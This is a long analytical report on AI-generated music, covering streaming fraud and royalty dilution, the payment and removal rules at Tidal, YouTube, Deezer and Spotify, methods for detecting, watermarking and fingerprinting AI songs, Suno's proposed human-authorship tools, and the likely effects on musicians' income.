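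These figures are approximate because they combine a range from June 2026 with fraud rates from 2025, and "up to 85 percent" is a maximum. Deezer also can't count fake accounts that pass for real listeners, so the true cost to artists is probably somewhat higher. Deezer has licensed its detection software to other companies since January 2026, so it benefits if they consider AI uploads a serious problem. But its low estimate of the harm to royalties does little to help sell the software, except as evidence that Deezer's own countermeasures work.

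CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy forecast that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028, a far higher figure than those estimates. The forecast is widely quoted, including in the same Deezer press releases. Dilution of the pool alone would cut musicians' streaming income by a quarter only if AI songs took a quarter of all paid streams, at least 50 times their current share on Deezer. The forecast also covers other income, such as fees for background music, where cheap AI tracks could replace human ones much sooner.

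### What Deezer's figures can tell us about other services

Deezer's upload figures probably apply fairly well elsewhere, because distributors usually send the same track to many services at once. Tidal, a smaller service owned by the payments company Block, found that 43 percent of recent deliveries were wholly AI-made (Boles, 2026, *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*). That is close to Deezer's result, although the match would be weaker evidence if Tidal used Deezer's software.

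Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its own playlists, which it says is why they get so few plays. On a service that recommended them like any other song, they could easily have a higher share of streams. Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube Music have far more listeners than Deezer, so a reliable count from any one of them would be more useful than further figures from Deezer.

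Deezer has some indirect evidence about its competitors. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. Most listeners evidently don't know that they have saved AI music, but the 57 percent figure suggests wide exposure more than heavy listening. If a typical newcomer had saved 500 tracks and AI songs were scattered among them at random, one AI song in every 600 tracks would be enough to produce that figure.

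AI tracks make up 6.3 percent of Tidal's catalogue, and 96 percent of them had no plays in the previous 90 days, according to the news aggregator AiSeek's *Tidal plans to remove about 27 million AI-labelled tracks* (2026). But Tidal had already stopped paying for these tracks by then, so anyone running fake accounts had no reason to play them there. The number of unplayed tracks might have been lower a year earlier.

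### The rules services have adopted

Streaming services can protect the pool by refusing to count fake plays, or by no longer recommending AI songs, no longer paying for them, or removing them. The table shows how the main services treated fully AI tracks in early December 2026.

| Service | Can people play them? | Do genuine plays earn subscription royalties? | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
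| Tidal | Until it removes them, starting on 9 December | No, since June | Rejects new deliveries from 9 December |
| YouTube | Yes | YouTube is phasing them out | They can still earn advertising money |
| Deezer | Yes, with some removals | Yes | No recommendations; no pay for fake plays |
| Spotify | Yes | Yes, above the general threshold | Removes spam; labels AI artist profiles |
| Apple Music | Yes | Apparently yes | Labels AI music |

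Tidal has gone furthest in restricting AI music. In June it decided to label fully AI tracks and stop paying royalties on them, though subscribers could still play them (Constantin, 2026, *TIDAL will cut off royalties for AI-generated music*). On 24 November Robert Anderson, who runs Tidal for Block, announced that it would remove all of these tracks by the start of 2027. Anderson estimated that there were about 29 million, while *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) gives 27 million. AiSeek found that reports pair the 27 million figure with 9 December and the 29 million figure with the end of the year.

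Removing the songs shouldn't change the pool much, since they had already stopped earning. It mainly affects listeners, who can no longer play these songs even if they search for them, as GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) notes. Tidal's experience since June also suggests that one small service can't reduce uploads much by refusing to pay. AI tracks kept arriving in huge numbers, presumably because uploaders could still earn money elsewhere.

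YouTube is a much bigger source of that money. On 4 December it said it was excluding fully AI tracks from payments funded by YouTube Music and YouTube Premium subscriptions. Its stated aim is to "reduce the spread of low quality tracks generated by AI" (Stereogum, *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music*, 2026). Songs that use AI only as a production aid still qualify (Boles, *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*, 2026).

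In the worked example, such a rule would return the rate to 1 cent. If people had been playing AI songs instead of human ones, the remaining 95 million streams would share the full $1 million and earn slightly more than a cent each. But YouTube's rule covers only subscriptions. *Suno Backs YouTube AI Payout Cut, Plans Human Badge* (Boles, 2026) reports that YouTube's Waleed Diab told Billboard that fully AI tracks can still earn a share of advertising revenue on the free service. People therefore still have some reason to keep uploading them, including for fraud.

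Deezer acts against fake plays more than against AI songs themselves. Since July it has taken down AI tracks that were used for fraud or had no streams for at least six months. It plans to let users hide AI music from their search results by the end of 2026. But AI songs with real listeners still earn royalties, and Deezer says any decision to stop paying them needs "careful consideration".

**Spotify** pays for AI songs on the same terms as other music, and had announced no plan to change this by early December. It concentrates on removing spam, and in September 2025 it reported removing more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months. That figure isn't a count of AI songs, because spam also includes duplicate uploads and very short tracks made to collect royalties. According to the distributor RouteNote, Spotify is also introducing an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles. The badge doesn't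 affect payment.

Faisal (2026) mentions in *Suno Backs YouTube's AI-Music Crackdown With 'Human-Authored' Badges and Liner Notes* that Apple Music has its own labelling system. The service doesn't appear to have a separate payment rule for AI songs.

Refusing to pay for AI songs can stop fraud that a search for fake plays would miss. A fraudster can make software imitate a human listener by pausing, skipping and playing a few real hits, but the recording still has to pass an AI detector. But the rule also takes money from people with genuine audiences. For example, a service might class Xania Monet's songs as fully AI because software generated the singing and the instruments, even though the words are her own poems.

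### Stopping songs at the distributor

A distributor can keep a song off every service at once, so its rules could have more effect than those of a single service such as Tidal or Deezer. In April 2026, Believe blocked songs made with Suno, but it stopped five months later when it signed its licence with Suno. In announcing the deal, Shulman noted that Believe's artists reach listeners through Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube.

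The reversal suggests that Believe objected more to unlicensed training than to the number of songs. But a licence doesn't protect other musicians' share of the royalty pool, which v6 songs reduce as much as v5 songs with the same number of plays.

The services have since made Believe's decision less valuable to Suno's users. If TuneCore distributes a fully AI song made with v6, Tidal will reject it and YouTube will pay only advertising money for it. The labels are also putting pressure on distributors. Universal has sued DistroKid, another large distributor, over AI "slop", and DistroKid has asked the court to dismiss the case.

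### Whether AI is an "implementation detail"

Shulman was partly right to call the use of AI in streaming fraud an implementation detail. On Deezer's figures, fake plays of AI tracks make up between 0.85 and 2.55 percent of all streams, while fake plays of all kinds make up 8 percent. So between two thirds and nine tenths of fake streams go to music that isn't fully AI. Removing every AI song from Deezer would leave most of the fraud in place, and fraudsters could go back to using stolen recordings, noise or music they made themselves.

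But AI songs attract much more fraud than other music. If 85 percent of their streams are fake, the rate for all other music is between 5.6 and 7.2 percent, which makes a stream of an AI track 12 to 15 times as likely to be fake. Smith's case shows one likely reason, since the scheme needed more songs than Smith could have recorded. AI generators matter because they remove this main practical limit on the fraud, even though the fraud is older than they are.

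Deezer overstates its case in the other direction. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, called fraud "the main driver" of fully AI uploads in a Deezer press release (2025), and the company has since described fraud as evidently their primary purpose. But the 85 percent figure describes streams, and fake accounts playing a few thousand tracks could produce most of those. The figure is weak evidence of why people uploaded the other tracks. Many of them may be hobbyists who released songs that nobody noticed, which is closer to Shulman's account of what people do with Suno.

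Shulman's distinction also leaves out AI songs that people actually play. These cost other musicians money without any fraud, because all songs are paid from the same pool. On Deezer the amount is small, but Deezer has deliberately kept it that way by not recommending the songs. Better fraud detection can't settle whether AI songs with honest listeners should share the money equally, because that is a question of fairness.

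### Suno's response to YouTube

On 7 December, three days after YouTube's announcement, Shulman published a blog post supporting it. Faisal quotes him as writing "We agree with YouTube's decision", but Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Suno-CEO pflichtet YouTube bei und setzt voll auf Selbstauskunft*, quotes him in German translation as agreeing only with "the spirit" of the decision. Schwarzkopp thinks the post does not make clear whether Suno would support the exclusion itself. Both report that Shulman wants payment to reward human creativity and accepts simple disclosure for songs with very little human input.

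YouTube's rule applies to fully AI-generated tracks whether their plays are real or fake. If Shulman accepts the principle behind it, he accepts that how a song was made can affect whether it deserves a share of the royalty pool, which is hard to square with calling AI an implementation detail. He tries to limit this concession by arguing that payment should depend on human effort and intention, not on the tools alone. But payments from the pool have never depended on effort, so a song that took ten minutes to write earns the same per stream as one that took ten years.

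Suno has good commercial reasons to take this position, although, as Faisal points out, some subscribers may question what they are paying for if their songs can't earn royalties. Opposing YouTube would have been awkward three months after Suno admitted taking training audio from the site. Supporting the rule may also do Suno little harm, since its download limits already discourage mass uploads and most users may have no interest in releasing their songs. Sequoia Capital summarised Shulman's view of the product as closer to gaming than to Spotify, which suggests that few users expect to earn money from it.

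How much Suno has given up depends on what "fully AI" means, and YouTube hasn't published a test. Suno says that users make more than 80 percent of its songs in Custom Mode, where they can supply lyrics and shape the style and structure, and it plans a "human-authored" badge for songs with enough human input. If YouTube excludes only songs made from a single short prompt, that would affect less than a fifth of Suno's output, or up to 1.4 million songs a day, most of which never leave the service. A rule against all songs whose singing and instruments are wholly generated would also exclude many Custom Mode songs, including those with lyrics that a user spent weeks writing.

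## How AI songs are identified and labelled

YouTube's and Tidal's rules on AI music work only if someone can tell which songs are fully AI-generated. Listeners are unreliable at this. Software does far better in laboratory tests, but its accuracy can fall sharply on music unlike its training examples. Suno has offered to supply some of the evidence needed to identify these songs.

### What listeners can hear

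In November 2025 Deezer and the polling company Ipsos published a survey that included a blind listening test. Du, Li and He (2026) report in *IncrementDET* that 97 percent of the 9,000 participants could not distinguish fully AI music from human music. That figure is the share of participants who failed the test, not the share of answers that were wrong. Guessing about one pair of songs would succeed half the time, so the test probably required several correct answers. If participants had to label three songs correctly, for example, guessing would succeed one time in eight.

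*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), a smaller experiment at a Brazilian university, gives a clearer picture of what people can hear. It paired songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit with songs by independent artists from a 2019 collection, which predates Suno. Each participant heard four pairs, each containing exactly one AI song. For each pair, they could pick one song as AI or answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell". A fifth pair, which included the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, checked that they were paying attention. The results cover the 308 people who passed this check and knew none of the other songs.

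Only 34 percent of participants' 1,232 answers were right. When participants picked one song, they were right 60 percent of the time. With random pairs they scored 53 percent, which is no better than chance. With similar pairs they scored 66 percent, and 75 percent if the songs had lyrics. A likely reason is that a metal song and a dance track differ in so many ways that signs of AI generation are hard to pick out, whereas listeners can compare the singers' consonants in two similar rock songs. But the evidence for the effect of similarity is weaker than the paper suggests. There were only ten similar pairs, and the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10) once the researchers allowed for some pairs being easier than others.

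Other things being equal, people who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those who had played for less than a year. Knowing about AI music services multiplied the odds by about 2.4, and each additional ten years of age reduced them by roughly a quarter. Formal lessons had no clear benefit. In their comments, participants mentioned vocals most often, and those who answered correctly relied more on vocals, sound and production.

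How human a song seems also depends on the model that generated it. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), people who didn't know who had composed the songs gave Suno's an average rating of 3.64 for how human they seemed, and those from a rival model, Stable Audio, 2.88. None of these tests used v6, and the newest songs in the Brazilian experiment were 18 months older than it, so 60 percent is probably too optimistic for Suno's current output.

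### Detectors trained on AI songs

A detector takes in audio and returns a score for how likely the music is to be AI-generated. Whoever runs the detector decides how high the score must be for a song to count as AI-generated. Engineers train it on human and generated songs, and it can learn from differences that listeners don't hear.

Many of these differences come from the codec. Its decoder expands a few numbers into thousands of sound samples by repeating the same steps, which can leave faint, evenly spaced peaks in the sound's spectrum. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) used these peaks to train a detector without any AI songs, by teaching it to recognise real recordings that had been passed through codecs. It identified 99.9 percent of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, which it had not encountered in training.

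Other clues are musical. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) found AI piano passages with more than ten notes at once, wind parts that left the player no time to breathe, and singing made of syllables that weren't words. They also tested 11 detectors on human music and on songs from ten generators, including versions 2 to 3.5 of Suno's model. The table shows how often six of the detectors were wrong. The unfamiliar human music is 8,672 tracks uploaded to a free archive before 2010.

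| Detector | Missed AI songs, known generators | False alarms, familiar human music | False alarms, unfamiliar human music |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet18 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Over 40% |
| SpecTTTra | 0.5% | 0.6% | Over 40% |
| M5 | 1.4% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Deezer's published method | 2.8% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| Ircam Amplify (commercial) | 28.9% | 9.0% | No figure |

AST and ResNet18 seem perfect until they are tested on human music from a new source. They had probably learned partly to recognise how the training collections were recorded and stored, which has nothing to do with AI. Deezer's method, which looks for the codec's peaks, did best on unfamiliar human music. But it also missed many AI songs when the researchers left a generator out of its training, so it may have done well on human music simply because it rarely labels any song as AI. The version Deezer runs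 on its service may perform differently.

Commercial detectors were inconsistent. Ircam Amplify identified all 250 Suno songs it was given but missed 93 percent of those from another generator, Riffusion. Resemble AI, whose product is mainly for detecting fake speech, missed 85 percent of the Suno songs and wrongly flagged 71 percent of the songs made by humans as AI-generated.

New generators cause the opposite error, in which AI songs pass as human. Du and colleagues cite earlier tests of SpecTTTra that used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged songs that are AI with the share of AI songs that the detector flags. SpecTTTra scored 0.972 out of 1 on the collection it was trained on, but 0.688 on YuE and 0.535 on Riffusion.

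In their own experiment, the researchers introduced twelve generators one at a time, ending with Suno, and set every detector to a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Their detector, IncrementDET, adds a small classifier for each new generator without changing the earlier ones. Before it had any examples of a new generator, it caught 57.2 percent of that generator's songs on average, while SpecTTTra caught at most 27.4 percent. With just 25 example tracks, IncrementDET caught 93.2 percent of the new generator's songs and still caught 99.2 percent of the others. Retraining SpecTTTra on the same 25 tracks raised its detection rate for the new generator to 84.6 percent but reduced its rate for the others to 43.1 percent.

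Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about detecting songs from new generators, since their best detectors often exceeded 95 percent accuracy on songs from a generator left out of training. But they trained the detectors on nearly 20,000 songs from most generators, and some of those generators shared training data with the one left out. Du and colleagues ran a harder test, with far fewer examples and without clues such as differences in sampling rate and loudness, so the two results are not directly comparable. Du and colleagues used only instrumental music, though, and singing might make songs from new generators easier to detect.

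Existing detectors could have missed many songs made with Suno v6 when it was first released, especially if v6 has a new codec. Developers could have closed that gap quickly, because anyone can make 25 songs with Suno in an afternoon.

### What a 1 percent error rate means

Suppose a service receives 100,000 new tracks, of which 60,000 are human and 40,000 are fully AI. If its detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the human tracks, the service will accuse 600 musicians, assuming each uploaded one track. If the detector also catches 95 percent of the AI songs, it flags 38,000 of them correctly, so 1.6 percent of its flags are wrong. The service could truthfully call it more than 98 percent reliable. But if that many tracks arrived every day, it would wrongly flag about 219,000 human tracks a year.

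The share of flags that are wrong depends on how much AI music there is:

$$\text{wrong share}=\frac{hf}{hf+(1-h)c}$$

In a back catalogue with only 5 percent AI music, a detector that catches 95 percent of AI songs and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones would flag 4,750 AI tracks and 950 human tracks per 100,000, so one flag in six would be wrong. A detector that works well on new uploads can therefore do much more damage when a service applies it to old music.

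One percent is also optimistic for unfamiliar music. At the 5.6 percent that Liu and colleagues measured for Deezer's published method, the number of musicians wrongly flagged would rise from 600 to 3,360. A service can lower that number by requiring a higher score before it flags a song, but it will then miss more AI songs. How high to set the score depends on the penalty. An incorrect label is easy to remove, but losing royalties or having a song taken down can cost a musician income she won't get back.

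### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark avoids much of this problem because the generator adds it deliberately. On 6 August 2026, Shulman announced that Suno planned to add one (Tate, 2026, *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable*). A month later, he wrote in his post about Believe that Suno had introduced watermarking and fingerprinting to identify its songs elsewhere and combat fraud.

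In a simple design, the generator adds a very quiet pattern *w* to the music *x*. The pattern looks random but comes from a secret key, and each of its values is +1 or −1. Anyone with the key can multiply the received audio by the pattern and take the average:

$$y_i=x_i+a\,w_i,\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_iw_i=a+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_iw_i$$

The music is unrelated to the pattern, so the last term tends to cancel out, leaving the strength *a* of the watermark. If the watermark is 1 percent as strong as the music, the expected result after ten seconds at 48,000 samples a second is about seven times the typical random error. A service that counts only results above five times that error will wrongly flag about one unmarked song in 3.5 million. In the earlier example, that would mean about one false accusation per 58 batches of 60,000 human tracks, instead of 600 per batch.

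Real watermarks are more elaborate, because they have to stay inaudible in quiet passages and survive ordinary changes to a file. Suno hasn't published its watermark's design or error rate. Even a perfect watermark would cover only songs that Suno has made since introducing it. A song from a generator that doesn't add watermarks won't have one, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a human made the music.

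Fingerprinting software matches a recording against a database, as Audible Magic did for the labels, without adding anything to the sound. If Suno fingerprints every song it generates, a service could submit an upload and learn which Suno song it matches, and perhaps which account made it. This would be especially useful against fraud, because it could link tracks released under different names.

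Fingerprinting fails when the song isn't in the database or has changed too much to match. At seven million songs a day, the database would also have to grow by about 2.5 billion songs a year. Unlike watermarking, fingerprinting could cover Suno's older songs, if the company still has them. But other generators would need databases of their own, and nobody can register every song that people make with open models on their own computers.

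*YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026) describes YouTube's new tool for finding AI copies of a singer's voice. Whether a song copies a voice is a separate question from whether it is AI-generated, because a song can be entirely AI-generated without sounding like any particular singer.

### Disclosure by the uploader

The simplest way to identify AI songs is to ask the people who upload them. In August 2026, Spotify began letting people disclose their use of AI when they upload music, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Uploaders can supply information that no detector could recover from the sound, such as who wrote the words. But disclosure depends on honesty, and people running fake accounts have no reason to be honest. Payment rules also discourage honesty, because disclosing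 AI use can now cost uploaders money.

Spotify's "AI Persona" badge marks profiles that present an AI creation as a human artist. Spotify says the badge is "not about how the music was made". It would presumably apply to the fictional gospel singer Solomon Ray, even though a human rapper is behind him, but not to someone who released songs generated from a single prompt under her own name and photograph.

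Listeners therefore see different labels on different services. Music industry bodies proposed a common system in 2026, with "AI" for fully generated tracks and "ai" for those made with some AI help. These labels may not have been the best choice, since they sound identical when spoken. Faisal reports that streaming services have not adopted the system.

### Why mixed tracks are harder

A detector's score measures its confidence that a song is AI-made, so a score of 60 percent doesn't mean that AI made 60 percent of the song. A detector trained only on wholly human and wholly AI songs has no examples of songs that combine the two.

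The AI part may also be short. If a three-minute song contains 20 seconds of generated music and the detector checks one random ten-second excerpt, the excerpt will overlap the AI part only about 18 percent of the time. Checking all 18 excerpts solves that problem but creates another. If each check has a 1 percent false alarm rate and the errors are independent, a wholly human song now has a 17 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Du and colleagues face the same difficulty because they run a separate classifier for each generator, and they correct for it by making every check stricter:

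$$f'=1-(1-f)^{1/n}$$

To keep the overall false alarm rate at 1 percent over 18 excerpts, each check could have a rate of only 0.056 percent. With a threshold that strict, the service would miss more AI music.

To test detectors on mixed human and AI work, Liu and colleagues had an AI model remix human compositions according to suggestions from professional musicians. The detectors missed between 0 and 40 percent of the remixes. Deezer's published method missed 37 percent, compared with 3 percent of ordinary AI songs. Real mixed tracks are probably harder to detect, because the AI model generated all the sound in these remixes, whereas a musician might add one AI guitar part to her own recording. Edited human recordings can also confuse detectors. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) therefore makes distinguishing them from AI versions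 of related songs a separate test.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as AI music, so better software can't fully solve the problem. The table shows what each method would probably find in five cases.

| Song | Detector | Suno's watermark | Suno's fingerprint database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno makes everything from one prompt | Probably AI | Present | Match |
| A poet writes the words and Suno makes the rest | Probably AI | Present | Match |
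| A band records a song and remasters it in Suno | Uncertain | Probably present | Probably a match |
| A singer adds one Suno guitar part to her recording | Uncertain | Possibly present | Uncertain |
| An open model makes everything from one prompt | Depends on its training | Absent | No match |

The results for the poet are the same as for the person who typed one prompt, because the audio contains no evidence of who wrote the words. The band could fare worse, since a watermark might link its song to an AI generator even though the band wrote and performed it.

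### Suno's Liner Notes and badge

Suno says it wants to address these cases. In his post about YouTube's decision, Shulman promised two tools within weeks. The first, "Liner Notes", provides private, read-only links that show how much human work went into a song. Creators can share these links with a collaborator, a distributor or a streaming service. The second is an optional "human-authored" badge for songs with a "minimum verifiable amount of human creativity".

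There is a good case for Liner Notes, because Suno has records that no detector can reconstruct, including a user's prompts, edits and uploads. They could help a songwriter show a service that she had uploaded her own demo and spent three weeks revising the song. Keeping them private also makes sense, since musicians have never had to publish their drafts. According to Schwarzkopp, Shulman wants any assessment to consider the whole creative process, and gives the example of an artist who writes, arranges and records a song in ordinary production software before remastering it in Suno. A service that looked only for traces of AI could treat that artist unfairly.

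According to Boles, Shulman also wrote that a simple disclosure "should be required" when one low-effort prompt produces a whole song. This is a real concession, because it would apply to the quickest way of using his own product. But Schwarzkopp points out that Suno has offered no mechanism for it. Both of the new tools are voluntary, and people who typed a single prompt have no reason to use either.

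Suno also hasn't published how much work would earn the badge or how it will verify that work, according to Boles. Faisal, citing the trade publication Music Ally, reports that in practice any song made with more than one prompt would qualify, even if the second prompt only edited the result of the first. If so, the badge would certify very little, because a user could use the second prompt to add a verse they wrote or just to make the drums louder.

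Suno's figure of more than 80 percent for Custom Mode is good evidence that most songs begin with more than a one-line request in Simple Mode's single prompt box. It doesn't show that users wrote the lyrics themselves, since they could have pasted them from a chatbot or, as GEMA's staff did in their tests, from another artist.

The figure also counts songs rather than users. If nine users each made one song in Simple Mode and a tenth made 50 in Custom Mode, 85 percent of the songs would come from Custom Mode, even though only one of the ten users had used it. The figure also doesn't show how many of these songs are released, which is what matters most to streaming services. If using Custom Mode were enough to earn the badge, more than 5.6 million songs a day could carry it.

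Suno also has a conflict of interest. Its subscriptions are worth more if users' songs can earn royalties, so both Suno and the users who ask for the badge gain from a low threshold. Boles calls the badge "a claim, not proof" and expects YouTube and Tidal to want independent checks before it affects any payment. Suno could reduce the conflict by publishing its criteria and letting an outside body inspect a sample of its records. The inspectors would still struggle to assess work done outside Suno and to tell whether a person wrote the text that a user pasted in.

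If Suno published totals from Liner Notes, they could also help test Shulman's claim that most professionals use AI without saying so, even though only some users would take part. Timing matters more to musicians whom a service has wrongly flagged, because Tidal scheduled its removals to begin before Suno had released either tool.

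## What changes for musicians and for people who never made music

Streaming services' rules on payment and labelling affect only the songs that people release, while Shulman's case for Suno rests on the far larger number that they keep to themselves. A father who uses Suno to make a bedtime song about his son's stuffed rabbit would never have hired a composer, so no musician loses work. A podcast producer who uses it to make a theme tune might otherwise have paid somebody $300. Shulman defends both kinds of use as people discovering the pleasure of making music.

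The effect on musicians depends largely on what each user would have done without Suno, which nobody records. Losses could add up even if Shulman is right about almost every track. Users make seven million tracks a day, and if one in 10,000 replaced a $100 job, musicians would lose about $25.6 million a year.

### How people use Suno

Shulman's main evidence is that 90 percent of Suno's daily users create something. The figure comes only from Suno, which hasn't published how it defines a user. It covers only daily users, so it leaves out people who tried the service once and lost interest. A high figure is also to be expected, since Suno exists for making songs and people who only want to listen can use Spotify.

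The number of people who come back is better evidence of enjoyment. Billboard obtained a pitch deck that Suno had shown investors, and Radio X relayed Billboard's account of it. About 25 percent of subscribers remain after 30 days. From one week to the next, Suno keeps 78 percent of its subscribers and 39 percent of all users. Some of those who leave have presumably finished what they came for, such as a song for a wedding. But most people who pay for Suno evidently don't make it a lasting hobby, though many people who buy a guitar give that up too.

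According to Blunt Magazine, the same deck put the average session at about 20 minutes and described the core users as mostly male and aged 25 to 34. *Doubling Down on Suno, the Platform for Creative Entertainment*, published in June 2026 by Suno investor Menlo Ventures, gave an average of 55 minutes, comparable to TikTok. Either the average session nearly tripled in length in about seven months or the two documents use different measures.

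*Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues, 2025) is an independent study of what people make with Suno and Udio. It draws on 101,953 songs collected from the two services' public pages between May and October 2024, about 81,000 of them from Suno. Most groups of prompts with similar meanings formed around a genre or an instrument, but others were about pets, coffee or summer. One group followed a template with a slot for the recipient's name, so an outside service was probably producing personalised songs in bulk. Fewer than half of the Suno songs had English lyrics.

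Their data also allow a rough check on Suno's claim that users make more than 80 percent of songs in Custom Mode. Only a quarter of the Suno songs had lyrics that a language model wrote from a description. For the other three quarters, which is close to Suno's figure, users presumably filled in the lyrics box themselves or asked for an instrumental. But these were public songs, and people may take more trouble over those.

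### Who hears the songs

Suno hasn't published how often people play the songs made on its service. The closest substitute is data from Neume, a smaller competitor. *Analysis of 123,000 AI-generated songs reveals a creation-consumption paradox* (Neume, 2026) covers songs made by more than 32,000 users over 13 months. Nearly half of the songs had never been played, apparently not even by the people who made them, and 97 percent had fewer than 50 plays. Users made fewer than four songs each on average, and 93 percent of those who made a birthday song never made another.

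The source is a press release that doesn't describe its methods, and Neume's users may differ from Suno's. Its findings support Shulman's claim that most people aren't trying to reach an audience. They fit less well with the other half of his cooking comparison, that people enjoy consuming what they make. Neume concludes that the makers don't care whether anyone listens, but play counts can't show that. At least some of the songs about depression and anxiety must have mattered to someone, because those were the songs people replayed most.

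Songs that people do release rarely find listeners either. According to Rareform Audio's *AI Music Slop*, researchers who analysed Spotify's catalogue found that nearly 93 percent of AI tracks had fewer than 1,000 plays. The share for all music is almost as high. Data from the research firm Luminate, cited in Music Business Worldwide's *The AI Music Streaming Flood*, show that about 88 percent of the 253 million tracks on streaming services had fewer than 1,000 plays in 2025, and 55.3 million had none. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Luminate counted one year's plays across several services. Still, most released songs get few plays, and using AI seems to make that only slightly more likely.

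### Whether people enjoy it and get better at it

Researchers have studied enjoyment directly, but in small groups and mostly with tools they built themselves. The most encouraging result for Shulman comes from *From Daily Song to Daily Self* (2026), in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people wrote songs about their lives with a conversational AI system. All of them finished their songs, and on average they rated their satisfaction with the process at 6.04 and with the music at 6.07, apparently out of 7. Sessions averaged 41 minutes, so participants did much more than type a line and wait. People often rate a researcher's tool generously, but these participants also faced a barrier to making music that practice alone wouldn't have removed.

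In *NoRe* (2025), 15 people added AI music to their journals for a week. They generally liked it, but only seven changed a prompt, and most found changing one difficult. One explained, "I just didn't have enough knowledge about music genres or musical elements." *Decomposing the Associative Chain* (2026) suggests why. Of the 194 valid responses to its questionnaire, 157 came from people with amateur-level experience, who tended to describe musical ideas through stories, emotions and scenes. Far fewer specified anything musical, such as a tempo. A text prompt suits such people at first, since they can ask for a song about running free across Utopia, but to fix a result that isn't quite what they imagined, they need musical vocabulary they never learned.

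*I made this (sort of)* (2025) describes a different difficulty for a more experienced user. A researcher who also makes music felt like a fraud when Suno and Udio produced work beyond the researcher's own skill, and wanted to take credit for choices the software had made. The paper offers a sensible test, which is whether the artist grows by using the tool. The answer was a partial yes, because wondering what a person could still add led the researcher to grow by making visuals, though not as a musician.

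One person's experience can't show what happens to beginners. To find out, someone would have to follow new Suno users and people starting an instrument for a year or two, then compare how many still made music and what they had learned.

Shulman's own example of musical pleasure is also a poor match for how people use Suno. He told Sequoia Capital that some of his fondest memories are of making music with friends, and that band practice "was so much fun", which is hard to reconcile with his 2025 remark about practice. By contrast, Lazarus reported that Amy Wu Martin, the Menlo Ventures partner who led the firm's investment in Suno, calls its attraction "single-player creation and consumption". Shulman seems aware of the gap, since he said a main aim for the following year would be to make Suno more social.

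### The work most exposed to a cheaper substitute

AI music is most likely to replace a musician when the buyer needs music for a practical purpose and doesn't mind who made it. The table applies that test to several kinds of work.

| Work | What the buyer needs | How an AI song can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Background music for video | The right mood and length | The video maker generates it instead of licensing a track |
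| Jingles and podcast themes | A short, memorable tune | The producer generates it instead of commissioning a composer |
| Session playing | One part that fits an existing recording | The software adds a part in the same key and tempo |
| Demos | A rough version that shows what a song could be | The songwriter generates the singer and band |
| Samples | A few seconds with the sound of an older record | The producer generates them instead of licensing the record |
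| Concerts and stars' recordings | A particular performer | It mostly can't |

Video makers need very little training to score their videos with Suno. For *VidTune* (2026), researchers watched eight of them use it for half an hour on their own videos, which ran from 2 to 17 minutes. Half had never used such a tool, and a short tutorial was enough to get them started. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that he is "much less into" background music for YouTube and that Suno chose to concentrate on songs with words. But Menlo Ventures lists video creators making soundtracks and brands experimenting with audio among Suno's uses.

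Suno's own marketing for Suno Studio said that generated parts would remove "the need to hire session musicians for missing parts", Scientific American reported. Christopher White, a music theorist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the magazine that most jobs writing jingles and podcast themes are "probably going to go away", though he thinks AI might make live performance more attractive.

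The effect on samples and demos is less obvious because musicians are the ones using the software. The Los Angeles producer Yannick "Thurz" Koffi and his collaborators generate snippets in the styles of different eras and use them where hip-hop producers would normally sample an old record. They save a licence fee, and the record's owners never learn that they might have earned one. A songwriter who makes demos with Suno gets a better idea of the song for less money, while the singer who used to record demos for a fee gets less work. AI can therefore help some musicians and reduce the income of others, and asking whether it is good or bad for "musicians" as a group obscures this difference.

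Listeners may switch too. C.C. Gong, another investor at Menlo Ventures, wrote that she had moved most of her listening to Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide. An investor is not a typical listener, but if many others did the same, musicians would lose streams to songs that stayed on Suno, where streaming services could not count them.

### What is known about musicians' income

The best-known estimate is still CISAC's December 2024 forecast that music creators would lose a total of €10 billion over the five years to 2028. The forecasters assumed that by 2028 AI music would take about 20 percent of streaming revenue and 60 percent of the revenue of music libraries, which license ready-made tracks for films and advertisements. They also assumed that the law would not change.

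The assumption about streaming now looks much too high, since AI songs' share of paid plays on Deezer would have to grow about fortyfold in two years to reach it. The assumption about music libraries is more plausible, because their customers usually want a mood more than a particular artist, but it is much harder to check, since libraries don't publish anything like Deezer's daily counts.

Musicians report in surveys that they use AI and fear it, but these surveys don't measure how much it has harmed them. Casini and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 35 percent of members of GEMA and its French counterpart, SACEM, had used AI in their work, rising to 51 percent of those under 35. More than 15,000 members took part, and 71 percent feared that AI could make it impossible for creators to earn a living. The figures on use give some support to Shulman's claim that professionals use AI more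 than they admit in public. But "AI" in such a survey can mean software that masters a finished recording, and the survey dates from Suno's first months as a public website.

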